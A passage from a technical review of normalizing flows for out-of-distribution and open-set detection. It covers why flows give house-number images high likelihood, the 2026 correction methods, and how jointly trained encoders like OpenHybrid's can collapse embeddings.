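Both image tests used digits as the known classes and more varied images as the unknown ones, which is the easy direction. Nalisnick and colleagues concede that the rejection rule may fail on other datasets because flows can give unknown images higher likelihood than known ones. With CIFAR-10 as known and SVHN as unknown, a threshold at the lowest training density would probably accept nearly every SVHN image. Such a threshold is lenient even in the easy direction, because a single odd training image can lower it.

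### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the coupling layers. In an image flow, a is the set of pixels that a layer uses to compute s and t, and b is the set it transforms. The flow can raise the likelihood by making s(a) large, but this also magnifies any error in −t(a), the prediction of b, and pushes z away from the centre of the Gaussian. A large s(a) therefore helps only where the prediction is accurate, so an image gets a high density if each layer can predict b well from a.

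With a checkerboard split, every hidden pixel is surrounded by visible ones, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A layer can therefore predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours without any information about what the picture shows. This works as well on a digit as on a shirt, and best in flat areas of one colour. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs of a RealNVP trained on clothing and found that its predictions were also accurate for MNIST digits, and that s was especially large in plain backgrounds.

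To stop the flow from predicting pixels from their neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one whose layers alternately predict the bottom half of the image from the top half and the top from the bottom. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The second reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained only on clothing could not have learned to predict one half of a digit from the other. They conclude that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it, and they call this co-adaptation.

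If these two mechanisms cause the failure, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the network that computes s and t so that it could pass on only a few numbers. With 50 or 10 numbers, a flow trained on clothing gave digits much lower likelihood than clothing, reversing the usual order. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, but house numbers still got slightly higher likelihood than faces. These results are good evidence that the mechanisms contribute to the failure, though they may not be the whole cause.

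The flows had the capacity to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two cleanly. But it assigned CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so this training did not generalise to a third dataset. Replacing pixels with embeddings from a pretrained network improved detection much more generally.

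### What the training data leave open

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the likelihood of the training data cannot by itself determine the density of unknown images. For any bounded density p and any number c, however large, there is another density p′ that equals p at every image in a given finite training set and is at least c at every image in a given finite set of other images.

The proof moves probability from one place to another.

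1. Draw a small ball around every training image, and shrink the balls until together they hold at most half of the probability. This is always possible because p has an upper limit.
2. Keep p unchanged inside the balls and remove all the probability outside them, which is at least half of the total.
3. Spread the removed probability evenly over tiny balls around the other images, with a total volume of 1/(2c). The density there is at least ½ ÷ 1/(2c), which equals c.

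The training loss is identical for p and p′, so other factors must determine which one a flow learns. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that these are the architecture and training procedure, and that both lead flows to assign high density to smooth, structured images of any kind. The construction is extreme, since p′ gives zero density to almost every new image of a known class, which a check on held-out images would immediately reveal. It shows that a good training likelihood does not guarantee good detection, but it does not explain why real flows, which fit held-out images well, assign higher density to house numbers.

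### Complexity, entropy and typical sets

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the simplicity of the images. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they started from random noise and averaged it over patches while keeping the image size fixed, which makes the images simpler. Simpler images tended to get higher likelihood. Their remedy compares the flow with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG:

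score = bits per dimension under the flow − bits per dimension after compression

A higher score is more suspicious. Suppose PNG needs 6 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for an image of a house number. Subtracting these from the flow's averages of 3.46 and 2.39 gives scores of −2.54 and −1.11, so the house number now looks more suspicious.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the images in a dataset are. For a dataset with distribution Q, the average log likelihood under a model p is

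average of log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ p) measures how badly the model p describes Q. The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the model. A model can therefore assign a high likelihood to a low-entropy dataset that it describes badly.

In the 2018 results, a Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for house numbers, so their entropy is at most 2.06 bits per dimension. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.39, of which at least 0.33 must come from the poor fit. That adds about 1,000 bits per image, but house numbers are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs that the model still gives them higher likelihoods.

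The formula also shows why likelihood ratios help. Subtracting the log likelihood under a second model cancels H(Q) and leaves the difference between the two divergences. The complexity score does this with PNG as the second model, and the relative Mahalanobis score has the same form.

Another explanation uses the same fact as Mahalanobis++, that nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, this length is √3,072, or about 55. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times as high as at that distance, but so little volume lies near the centre that a draw practically never lands there. The region containing nearly all the draws is called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that house numbers lie outside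 the typical set, in a region of high density. This would explain why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

Their test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It estimates the entropy as the average of −log p over the training images and flags a batch of images if the batch's average is too far from that estimate. They designed it for batches of any size, including a single image. It cannot detect unknown images whose typical set lies inside that of the known ones.

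### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers disagree most deeply about whether a perfect model would also fail. Under the typical-set account, it could. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) takes a similar view. Its generalised typicality test worked well where plain likelihood had failed, so the failures alone do not prove that the flows are badly calibrated. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that the flows have instead learned the wrong density.

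A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give zero density to any image that could never appear in it. If house numbers are such images, so that the known and unknown images don't overlap, their divergence from the model is infinite, and no difference in entropy can offset that. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this, and because real flows give house numbers a high density, they conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem.

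Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is an unreliable anomaly score even when the model fits perfectly, because it depends on how the data are represented. In one dimension, for example, replacing each value with its percentile loses no information but makes the density the same everywhere, so density no longer shows which values are unusual. A density threshold therefore assumes that the representation is suitable, and there is little reason to expect this of raw pixels.

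The entropy and typical-set accounts also lead to different tests. The typicality test uses only the entropy of the known images, so it accepts an unknown dataset whose average likelihood matches theirs. This can happen when the unknown dataset has a lower entropy and a larger divergence.

The entropy and pixel-prediction explanations are more compatible. A flat background has low entropy and is easy to predict, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe how a coupling layer uses that predictability. But entropy differences alone would not explain why the type of flow sometimes matters a great deal. With clothing as known and digits as unknown, RealNVP and Glow had AUROCs of 10.8% and 13.3%. A residual flow reached 88.0% in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), although differences in image preparation may account for part of the gap. With CIFAR-10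 and SVHN, every type of flow fails, including the residual flow, which has an AUROC of 2.6%.

### Attempts at repair in 2026

Kim and Yoon proposed a correction based on entropy, and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) proposed one based on the noise a flow produces. Both papers also retested the older corrections. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the known dataset first in each column heading.

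| Flow and score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual flow (Kim and Yoon): likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 1.6 | 99.7 |
| Complexity | 79.4 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 99.1 |
| Typicality | 88.7 | 36.3 | 94.9 | 99.4 |
| Entropy correction | 99.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of embeddings alone | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Continuous flow (Bomatter and colleagues): likelihood | 10.5 | 49.6 | 17.9 | 98.0 |
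| Complexity | 78.2 | 61.5 | 7.7 | 72.9 |
| Typicality | 79.0 | 42.1 | 65.6 | 95.4 |
| Noise test | 94.6 | 67.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

Both older corrections help greatly with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but neither is reliable. Typicality does worse than guessing on CelebA faces, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and vary less. With CelebA as known and SVHN as unknown, the complexity score gets 80.0% in one paper and 7.7% in the other, so its success depends heavily on the flow or on implementation details.

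Kim and Yoon raise the entropy of suspicious images by adding noise to them. In a first experiment they added noise only to the house numbers, and AUROC approached 100% at a standard deviation of about 0.01. A real detector doesn't know which images are unknown, so their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), estimates this from embeddings:

1. Store the embeddings of all known training images, computed by a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet.
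2. Find the highest cosine similarity between the new image's embedding and any stored one.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the image with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − similarity).
4. Score the noisy image by its log likelihood under the flow.

The results are excellent, but the flow seems to contribute little to them. Using the similarity from step 2 directly as the score equals or beats SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise does about as well as SPEM. This implies that the flow mostly measures how much noise step 3 added, which is determined by the similarity.

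Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can help when similarity is a weak signal, but they do not claim to beat the similarity score. They simulated a weak signal by drawing random similarities with an AUROC of about 76%. With SVHN known and CIFAR-10 unknown, SPEM raised the AUROC to 81.6%. But the flow's likelihood alone reaches 99.7% on that pair, so adding noise based on a weak signal made the detector much worse than leaving the images unchanged.

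Bomatter and colleagues use a single network, a continuous flow, which they run backwards to turn an image into noise. They then use two statistics to check whether the 3,072 resulting numbers look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the numbers with the Gaussian bell curve. The other statistic, which detects repeating patterns, is the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. It should be about 1 for pure noise and higher for noise with structure. They convert each statistic to a percentile among held-out known images and use the larger percentile as the score.

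This exploits an observation by Kirichenko and colleagues that the outlines of an unfamiliar image often remain visible in z. The likelihood does not reflect such patterns because its Gaussian term depends only on the length of z, which stays the same when the same numbers are rearranged into an outline.

The noise test gives the best result of any method in its paper on five of six dataset pairs. Its weakest result is 67.1%, for faces against CIFAR-10. It detects damage to known images much better, with an AUROC of 97% for JPEG compression and 95% for pixelation. This sensitivity could cause many false rejections in open-set recognition, as it could for a density gate. The test also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise.

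Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examine the path between data and noise instead of its end point. They treat correct pronunciation as the known class and try to detect single mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children reading aloud. They use a continuous flow built for speech synthesis and track only the coordinates for one sound. When calculating the density, they set the motion of all other coordinates to zero so that changes elsewhere in the recording do not affect the result.

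Training encourages such a flow to move data along straight lines, so a bent path may indicate something unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues measured straightness by the angle between the path so far and the direct line from start to finish. Used alone, this angle gave an AUROC of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Comparing it with the angle computed under different context information raised the AUROC to 73.8%, while a likelihood ratio reached 66.8%. A method based on speech recognition, trained to tell sounds apart, reached 91.5%.

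## Does training the flow and the classifier together work?

A flow that models embeddings avoids the problems of modelling raw pixels, but it can use only the information the encoder keeps. An encoder trained only to separate cats from dogs may discard features that would distinguish a fox from both. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the encoder, classifier and flow together in a system called OpenHybrid, so that the density loss also shapes the embedding.

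### One embedding for two tasks

OpenHybrid's encoder turns each image into 512 numbers, which both the classifier and the flow read. In the DIGLM, by contrast, the classifier reads the output of the flow, which Zhang and colleagues believed loses information about the classes. Their flow is a residual flow with ten blocks. Training minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ × density loss

The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the correct class). The density loss is the average of −log p(z) over the training images, in bits per dimension. The main experiments use λ = 1.

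Training alternates between updating the encoder and the flow to lower the density loss and updating the encoder and the classifier to lower the classification loss.

In use, OpenHybrid rejects an image if its log density is below a threshold τ, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label:

τ = lowest log density of any training image + 80

The DIGLM sets its rejection threshold by subtracting a slack from the lowest training density, so it accepts every training image. OpenHybrid adds a slack of 80 instead, so it rejects the training image with the lowest density and any others within 80 of it. Zhang and colleagues chose this value empirically and used it for every dataset.

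This threshold depends heavily on one extreme image. If the lowest training log density is −700 and the next lowest is −640, the threshold is then −620. Deleting the lowest-density image raises the threshold to −560, so the system also rejects every new image that scores between −620 and −560. The deleted image could easily be a blurred or mislabelled photograph.

A percentile is much more stable. *Not All Inputs Are Valid* (Fang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a flow to reject text queries unrelated to a video, and sets the boundary at the 5th percentile of the known queries' log densities. In the six-class CIFAR-10 split, which has 30,000 training images, 1,500 would lie below the 5th percentile, so deleting one would hardly move the boundary.

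### The results of 2020

The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over five random choices of known classes. C2AE detects unknown classes with autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Zhang and colleagues ran their own implementation of the DIGLM, once as designed and once with artificial unknown images in training.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
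|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| C2AE | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| DIGLM | 64.3 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 52.0 |
| DIGLM with artificial unknowns | 72.1 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| OpenHybrid | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 |

OpenHybrid beat OpenMax by more than 25 points on CIFAR-10, but it beat C2AE by 5.5 points there and by only 0.7 on CIFAR+10. The softmax and OpenMax baselines were also weak. MetaMax later reached 93.8% on the six-class CIFAR-10 split using only a classifier's logits.

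OpenHybrid also did well with all ten CIFAR-10 classes known and SVHN unknown. Its AUROC was 99.8%, compared with about 6% for flows on raw pixels. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown set instead, its AUROC was 95.1%, and with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, it was 85.6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder gathers the many clusters of natural images into a shape that suits the flow's single-peaked Gaussian, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for the SVHN result is that modelling embeddings improves detection by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved detection by giving a flow the embeddings of a pretrained network, without joint training. The SVHN result is therefore good evidence for modelling embeddings, but only weak evidence that training everything together helps.

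### Joint training against a pretrained encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested joint training more directly by training the encoder and classifier, then freezing both and fitting the flow. The table gives F-scores.

| Dataset | Frozen encoder | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.847 | 0.942 |
| SVHN | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.865 |

These are large gains, but an F-score depends on the threshold, and both versions used a slack of 80, which can suit one model and not the other. If one model's log densities for known images span 100 and another's span 1,000, adding 80 to the minimum could reject most known images with the first model and very few with the second. An AUROC for the frozen version would show whether joint training improves the ranking of images, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They do plot the densities for one split of MNIST, the easiest of the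 datasets. The unknown digits overlap less with the known ones after joint training, which suggests a real improvement there. In the earlier experiment on electric motors, Posterior Network also detected unknown classes much better with joint training.

On MNIST, OpenHybrid reached AUROCs of 99.3%, 99.5% and 99.8% with λ, the weight on the density loss, set to 0.5, 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to λ. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, and the choice of optimiser may have hidden any effect. Adam updates the encoder and flow using the density loss, and it divides each gradient by its recent size. If those updates use the density loss alone, multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes them.

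The other test varied the depth of the flow on CIFAR-10. Flows with 4, 8, 10 and 16 blocks reached 94.5%, 94.8%, 95.0% and 95.8% respectively. The shallowest flow did nearly as well as the deepest, perhaps because the encoder learns to produce embeddings that are easy to model.

### What happens to accuracy on known classes?

Zhang and colleagues write that detecting unknown classes does not affect how their approach classifies known ones. This is true of the rejection step, which accepts or rejects an input without changing its label. But the density loss also changes the encoder, which the labels depend on. The OpenHybrid experiments do not test whether this affects closed-set accuracy, because they do not include a comparison with the same encoder and classifier trained without the flow.

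Zhang and colleagues report an "overall accuracy" of 86.8% on CIFAR-10. If this counts rejected unknown images as correct, and the test used all 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown test images, then 8,680 decisions were correct. At most 4,000 of these were rejections, so the system correctly labelled at least 4,680 known images. Closed-set accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 100%.

Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later tested a similar design with and without the flow. They attached the flow to the embedding of a Wide ResNet-28-10 and trained everything together. With the flow, accuracy was 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.0% and 80.5% without it. Joint training therefore need not reduce accuracy, although it did in Bui and Liu's tests of Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network.

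### Raising the density by shrinking the embedding

Under the joint objective, the encoder can raise the density by shrinking the embedding z, because the flow's formula accounts for changes of volume between z and the Gaussian but not between the image and z. This flaw does not arise when the encoder is frozen.

Suppose the encoder halves all 512 coordinates. The same probability now occupies a volume 2⁵¹² times smaller, so once the flow has adapted, every log density is higher by 512 × ln 2, or about 355. This lowers the loss by 1 bit per dimension. A classifier that guesses uniformly among six classes has a classification loss of ln 6, or 1.79. With λ = 1, two halvings would lower the total loss by 2, which is more than guessing would add. The encoder could keep halving the coordinates, and the loss would fall without limit.

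Uniform shrinking does not harm detection by itself. It raises the log-density of every image, known or unknown, by 355, so their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The threshold also rises by 355 because it is based on the lowest training density. Detection suffers when the encoder shrinks some directions until they hold no information.

In an invented example with two coordinates, the first separates cats from dogs. The second doesn't separate them, but it would reveal foxes as an unknown class, because foxes lie 6 units from the known animals' mean along it.

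| What the encoder does to the second coordinate | Standard deviation of known images | Distance of foxes from the mean | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Divides it by 10 for all images | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Compresses only the known images | 0.1 | 6 | 60 |
| Sets it to 0 for all images | 0 | 0 | none |

Joint training is meant to produce the third row, but it can produce the fourth. The density loss is the same for the second and third rows, because the known images are the same in both and no foxes appear in training. The loss is lower for the fourth row, because the density goes to infinity as a coordinate is squeezed to a single value.

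The classification loss counteracts only part of this. It penalises an encoder that brings cats and dogs together, which protects the first coordinate. It does little to prevent uniform shrinking, because the classifier can double its weights and produce the same logits from an embedding half the size. It also doesn't protect directions that the classifier doesn't use. The first layer of OpenHybrid's classifier reduces the 512 numbers to 100, so the encoder can erase at least 412 directions without changing any class score.

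OpenHybrid's results show that its encoder kept some of the information useful for detecting unknown classes on the benchmarks tested. But Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the classification loss keeps the features needed to detect an unknown class, or measure how much the encoder discards.

### An attempt to preserve volume

Cao and Zhang identified the missing term. Their correction, for images that lie on a surface with as many dimensions as the embedding, is

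log p(x) = log p(z) + log(volume factor of the encoder)

When the encoder halves the scale of the embedding, the volume factor falls by exactly as much as p(z) rises, so shrinking the embedding no longer raises the likelihood. OpenHybrid's use of p(z) in place of p(x) has been called a mistake.

This objection is right about the training objective but much less convincing about the score. Once training is over, p(z) is a proper density of embeddings, just as it is with a frozen encoder, and the density of images is known to detect unknown classes poorly.

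The volume factor takes a lot of computation, so Cao and Zhang try to keep it close to 1 instead. Their encoder consists of residual blocks of the form x + g(x). If g changes at most β times as fast as x, with β below 1, each block scales distances by a factor between 1 − β and 1 + β, so no block can collapse a direction. They limit how fast g changes by using spectral normalisation, which scales down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch its input too much.

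They use a limit of 6 in the image experiments, which the theory does not cover. Even a limit of 1 would allow g(x) = −x, and the block would then output zero for every input. They explain that their method overestimates how much convolutional layers stretch their inputs, so the real limit is lower than 6, but they don't show that it is below 1. They also warn that preserving volume too strictly harms detection, because the encoder then does little more than copy its input.

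With spectral normalisation, Cao and Zhang reported an AUROC of 100% on every pair of datasets they tried, and slightly higher accuracy than plain training. Without it, and with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, AUROC averaged 99.8% on SVHN and 95.1% on CIFAR-100, but individual runs ranged from below 90% to 100%. They did not release their code.

### An independent rebuild

No one appears to have published an independent reproduction of OpenHybrid's own benchmark results. The closest work is *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models* (Schlumbom, 2024), which describes a rebuild of Cao and Zhang's system, whose design is almost the same. Schlumbom searched extensively for settings that would reproduce the reported 100% but found none. The table compares AUROCs in per cent, with the known dataset first in each column heading.

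| System | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Zhang: plain softmax | 92.3 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Cao and Zhang: joint training with spectral normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Schlumbom: density from joint training | 97.4 | 90.6 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| Schlumbom: softmax of the same network | 94.7 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 83.3 |

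When CIFAR-10 is the known set, the density beats the same network's softmax by three to four points. These figures probably overstate the density's performance, because Schlumbom chose between configurations by their AUROC on CIFAR-100, the unknown set. When CIFAR-100 is the known set, the density does far worse than softmax, although the network labels 80.7% of known images correctly, as a plain Wide ResNet would. Detection can therefore fail without lowering accuracy on known classes. Schlumbom also applied the system to stink bugs in New Zealand, where invasive species look much like native ones, and performance was again low compared with the standard benchmarks.

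In any case, the reported 100% is hard to believe for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Schlumbom found the same photograph of a van in both test sets, labelled "car" in one and "bus" in the other, and it got the same density both times. One shared image would barely lower AUROC, but CIFAR-100 also contains pickup trucks and buses that closely resemble CIFAR-10's trucks and cars. Schlumbom and Frank (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude that perfect detection is impossible on this benchmark.

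### Watching the embedding collapse

Schlumbom's experiments also confirm that the encoder exploits the flaw in the objective. In one test, Schlumbom moved every coordinate of the CIFAR-10 test embeddings halfway towards the overall mean. The trained flow assigned distinctly higher densities to these compressed embeddings, so the density loss rewards an encoder trained on it for compressing.

The effect of training the flow and the classifier together depends on λ, and it changes abruptly. In short training runs with CIFAR-10 as the known data, λ = 0.00359 gave an AUROC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and 94.6% on SVHN. Raising λ by 2%, to 0.00367, cut these to 50.0% and 54.9%, about the same as guessing. The flow's log volume factor rose from 0.1 to 1,113, which is equivalent to stretching each of the embedding's 640 coordinates almost sixfold to undo the encoder's compression. At λ = 0.1, the coordinates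 of the test embeddings averaged 0.963 with a standard deviation of 0.064, so nearly every image had almost the same embedding.

If λ is too small, however, the flow learns too slowly to model the embeddings well. Schlumbom used 0.000375 for CIFAR-10, while Cao and Zhang had used 0.06, a value at which the rebuilt system did no better than chance. The two values may be on different scales. Zhang and colleagues divided the density loss by the number of coordinates, but Schlumbom did not. If Cao and Zhang did too, their 0.06 corresponds to about 0.00009 on Schlumbom's scale, well below the point of collapse.

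Choosing λ is difficult when no unknown images are available. Cao and Zhang recommend the largest value that leaves accuracy on known classes intact. In the rebuild, accuracy was nearly constant over a wide range of small values and dropped only when λ was far past the point where detection failed, so this rule could select a collapsed model. Schlumbom instead suggests keeping λ below the value at which the flow's volume factor jumps, which can be checked with only known images.

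The collapse also occurs on a problem with an easy solution. Schlumbom generated 9-by-9-pixel images of stripes, with horizontal and vertical stripes as the known classes and diagonal stripes as the unknown one. A tiny hand-built encoder with one horizontal-edge detector and one vertical-edge detector separates all three classes. An encoder of the same form, trained jointly with a flow at λ = 0.01, learned this solution and detected diagonal stripes almost perfectly. At λ = 1, it pushed the embeddings close together and also lost accuracy on the known classes.

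Strict volume preservation does not work for every dataset. On a synthetic dataset of five concentric rings, each its own class, a spectral limit of 0.9 gave 94% accuracy, but the density was concentrated on the innermost ring. A limit of 0.1 preserved volume much better but reduced accuracy to 20%, the same as random guessing. The encoder has to distort the space to separate the rings, and this distortion changes the densities.

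Schlumbom tried the milder remedy of penalising the gap between the classes with the highest and lowest average log density. On the rings, the penalty nearly closed the gap and kept accuracy at 90%. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it raised AUROC on SVHN from 97.4% to 98.6% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 90.6% to 87.9%. Evening out the density of the known classes seems to make unknowns that are very different from them easier to detect, and similar ones harder.

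Rescaling the embeddings had a much larger effect. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, detection was good when each embedding was divided by its largest coordinate and failed completely when it wasn't. Schlumbom attributes this to the encoder responding more strongly to changes in the image. The division may also help because it removes most of the reward for shrinking all the coordinates together.

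OpenHybrid may be less prone to collapse than the rebuilt system because it has a smaller encoder and alternates its updates. It is puzzling that Zhang and colleagues describe passing its flow's input through a logit transform, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which accepts only numbers between 0 and 1. Pixels fit that range after rescaling, but embeddings normally have no such limits. When Schlumbom rescaled the embeddings to allow the transform, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.6% to 75.4%.

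### Putting a ceiling on the density

The same problem occurs in image generation, where *SimFlow* (2025) trains an encoder and a flow together and uses another remedy. The encoder gives each image a mean μ and adds Gaussian noise to it. When the noise variance σ² is learned, it tends to shrink, so *SimFlow* fixes it at a constant.

Fixed noise puts a ceiling on the density, because the noisy embeddings can never be more concentrated than the noise itself. In D dimensions,

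average log p(z) ≤ −(D ÷ 2) × log(2πeσ²)

For D = 512 and σ = 1, the average log density cannot exceed about −726, however far the encoder shrinks the means. Shrinking the means would also start to raise the classification loss. If the encoder halves the means and the classifier doubles its weights to compensate, the noise is doubled too, and the known classes become harder to tell apart. The fourth row of the fox example would still be possible, since the noise does not force the encoder to keep a direction that the classifier ignores. *SimFlow* differs because it generates images, so its embedding must hold enough detail to rebuild them.

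*SAFe* (2026), a flow-based method for finding unfamiliar objects in street scenes, avoids joint training. It extracts the features of all training images in advance and trains only the flow, so the features cannot shrink to lower the density loss.

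## How well does a flow work on the embeddings of a frozen encoder?

Fitting a flow to the embeddings of a frozen encoder cannot cause the encoder to discard information, and it does not change the classifier's predicted labels. Detecting unknown classes then depends on whether their embeddings differ from those of known classes, and whether the flow assigns lower density to the unknown ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper on why flows on raw pixels fail. They passed CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN images through an EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a RealNVP on the 1,792-dimensional embeddings of one dataset at a time. Known images had a higher average density than unknown images in all six pairings. AUROC was at least 99.98% in five of them, but only 73.3% with CIFAR-10 known and SVHN unknown. A RealNVP trained on raw pixels had an AUROC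 of 6.0% on that pair. The embeddings have more than half as many coordinates as the images, so the lower dimension alone cannot explain the improvement.

Embeddings from ImageNet encoders can probably distinguish animals from house numbers, despite the weak result on SVHN. Kim and Yoon's similarity score reached 99.5% on the same pair with embeddings from another ImageNet encoder, after they clipped its largest activations. Their score is a cosine similarity, so it ignores embedding length, which later turned out to matter a great deal for flows.

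### Starting from a Gaussian

Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, built their flow on the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. A Gaussian is itself a simple flow, because subtracting the mean, rotating the embeddings onto their main directions of variation and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns Gaussian data into a standard Gaussian. Zisselman and Tamar prove that the linear flow with the highest likelihood has the same mean and covariance as the training data.

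They then add coupling layers whose shift and log-scale start at zero. These layers initially copy their input, so the whole flow starts with the Gaussian's density, and training only has to learn how the data differ from it. Zisselman and Tamar call this difference the residual, but the layers are ordinary coupling layers, not the x + g(x) layers of the residual flow described earlier.

The full detector works as follows.

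1. At the end of each block of the classifier, average the activations over all positions in the image to get one vector. Subtract the mean vector of the image's class, and fit one linear map for all classes.
2. For each class at each of these layers, train ten coupling blocks on top of the linear map. Stop when the likelihood of held-out known images stops rising.
3. Change a new image slightly in the direction that raises its density, and record the highest density over all classes at each layer.
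4. Add up the layers' scores, using weights from a logistic regression that separates known images from a sample of other images.

Step 4 needs images to stand in for unknown classes. Zisselman and Tamar tried both real images from the unknown datasets and adversarial versions of known images, which require no unknown data. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

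| Unknown images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images | Deep Residual Flow, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on unknown images | Deep Residual Flow, tuned on unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.2 | 95.1 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 76.9 | 90.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| LSUN | 66.2 | 87.2 | 98.2 | 99.0 |

The flow beats the Mahalanobis score by 21 points on LSUN when there are no unknown images for tuning, but by less than one point when there are. Tuning on LSUN images raises the Mahalanobis score by 32 points, more than switching to the flow does. Much of the flow's advantage in this table may therefore come from being less sensitive to badly chosen layer weights, which is still useful to anyone who has no unknown images.

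The small change that step 3 makes to each image does not always help. In the SVHN test above, leaving it out lowered the flow's AUROC to 90.7%, below the Mahalanobis score. With a DenseNet instead of the ResNet, leaving it out raised the flow's AUROC from 87.9% to 91.4%.

A test on a single layer removes the effect of the weights. On the first layer of a ResNet, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and TinyImageNet as the unknown, the residual version reached 98.4%, while the Mahalanobis score and a flow without the Gaussian start both reached 97.0%. The ordinary flow's AUROC started low and rose erratically, which made it hard to decide when to stop training.

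Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, trained an ordinary flow, RealNVP, on embeddings of TinyImageNet. Training failed after about 50 epochs, producing undefined values (NaN), and lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure. One possible cause is a direction in which the embeddings do not vary, because a flow can raise the density without limit by narrowing its distribution along that direction. Zisselman and Tamar drop directions with zero variance before they train the coupling layers.

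### One flow for all classes

Deep Residual Flow needs a separate flow for every class and layer. Aathreya and Canavan (2024) point out in *FlowCon* that a ResNet-18 with 100 classes and four layers requires 400 flows. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 4,000. Each flow also has little training data. Zisselman and Tamar hold out 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, which leaves about 400 per class.

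FlowCon trains a single RealNVP on the embeddings that enter the final layer, and uses the class labels in an extra loss. For each image i, the network produces an output z_i and a Gaussian N_i with its own mean and spread. The similarity of image j to image i is

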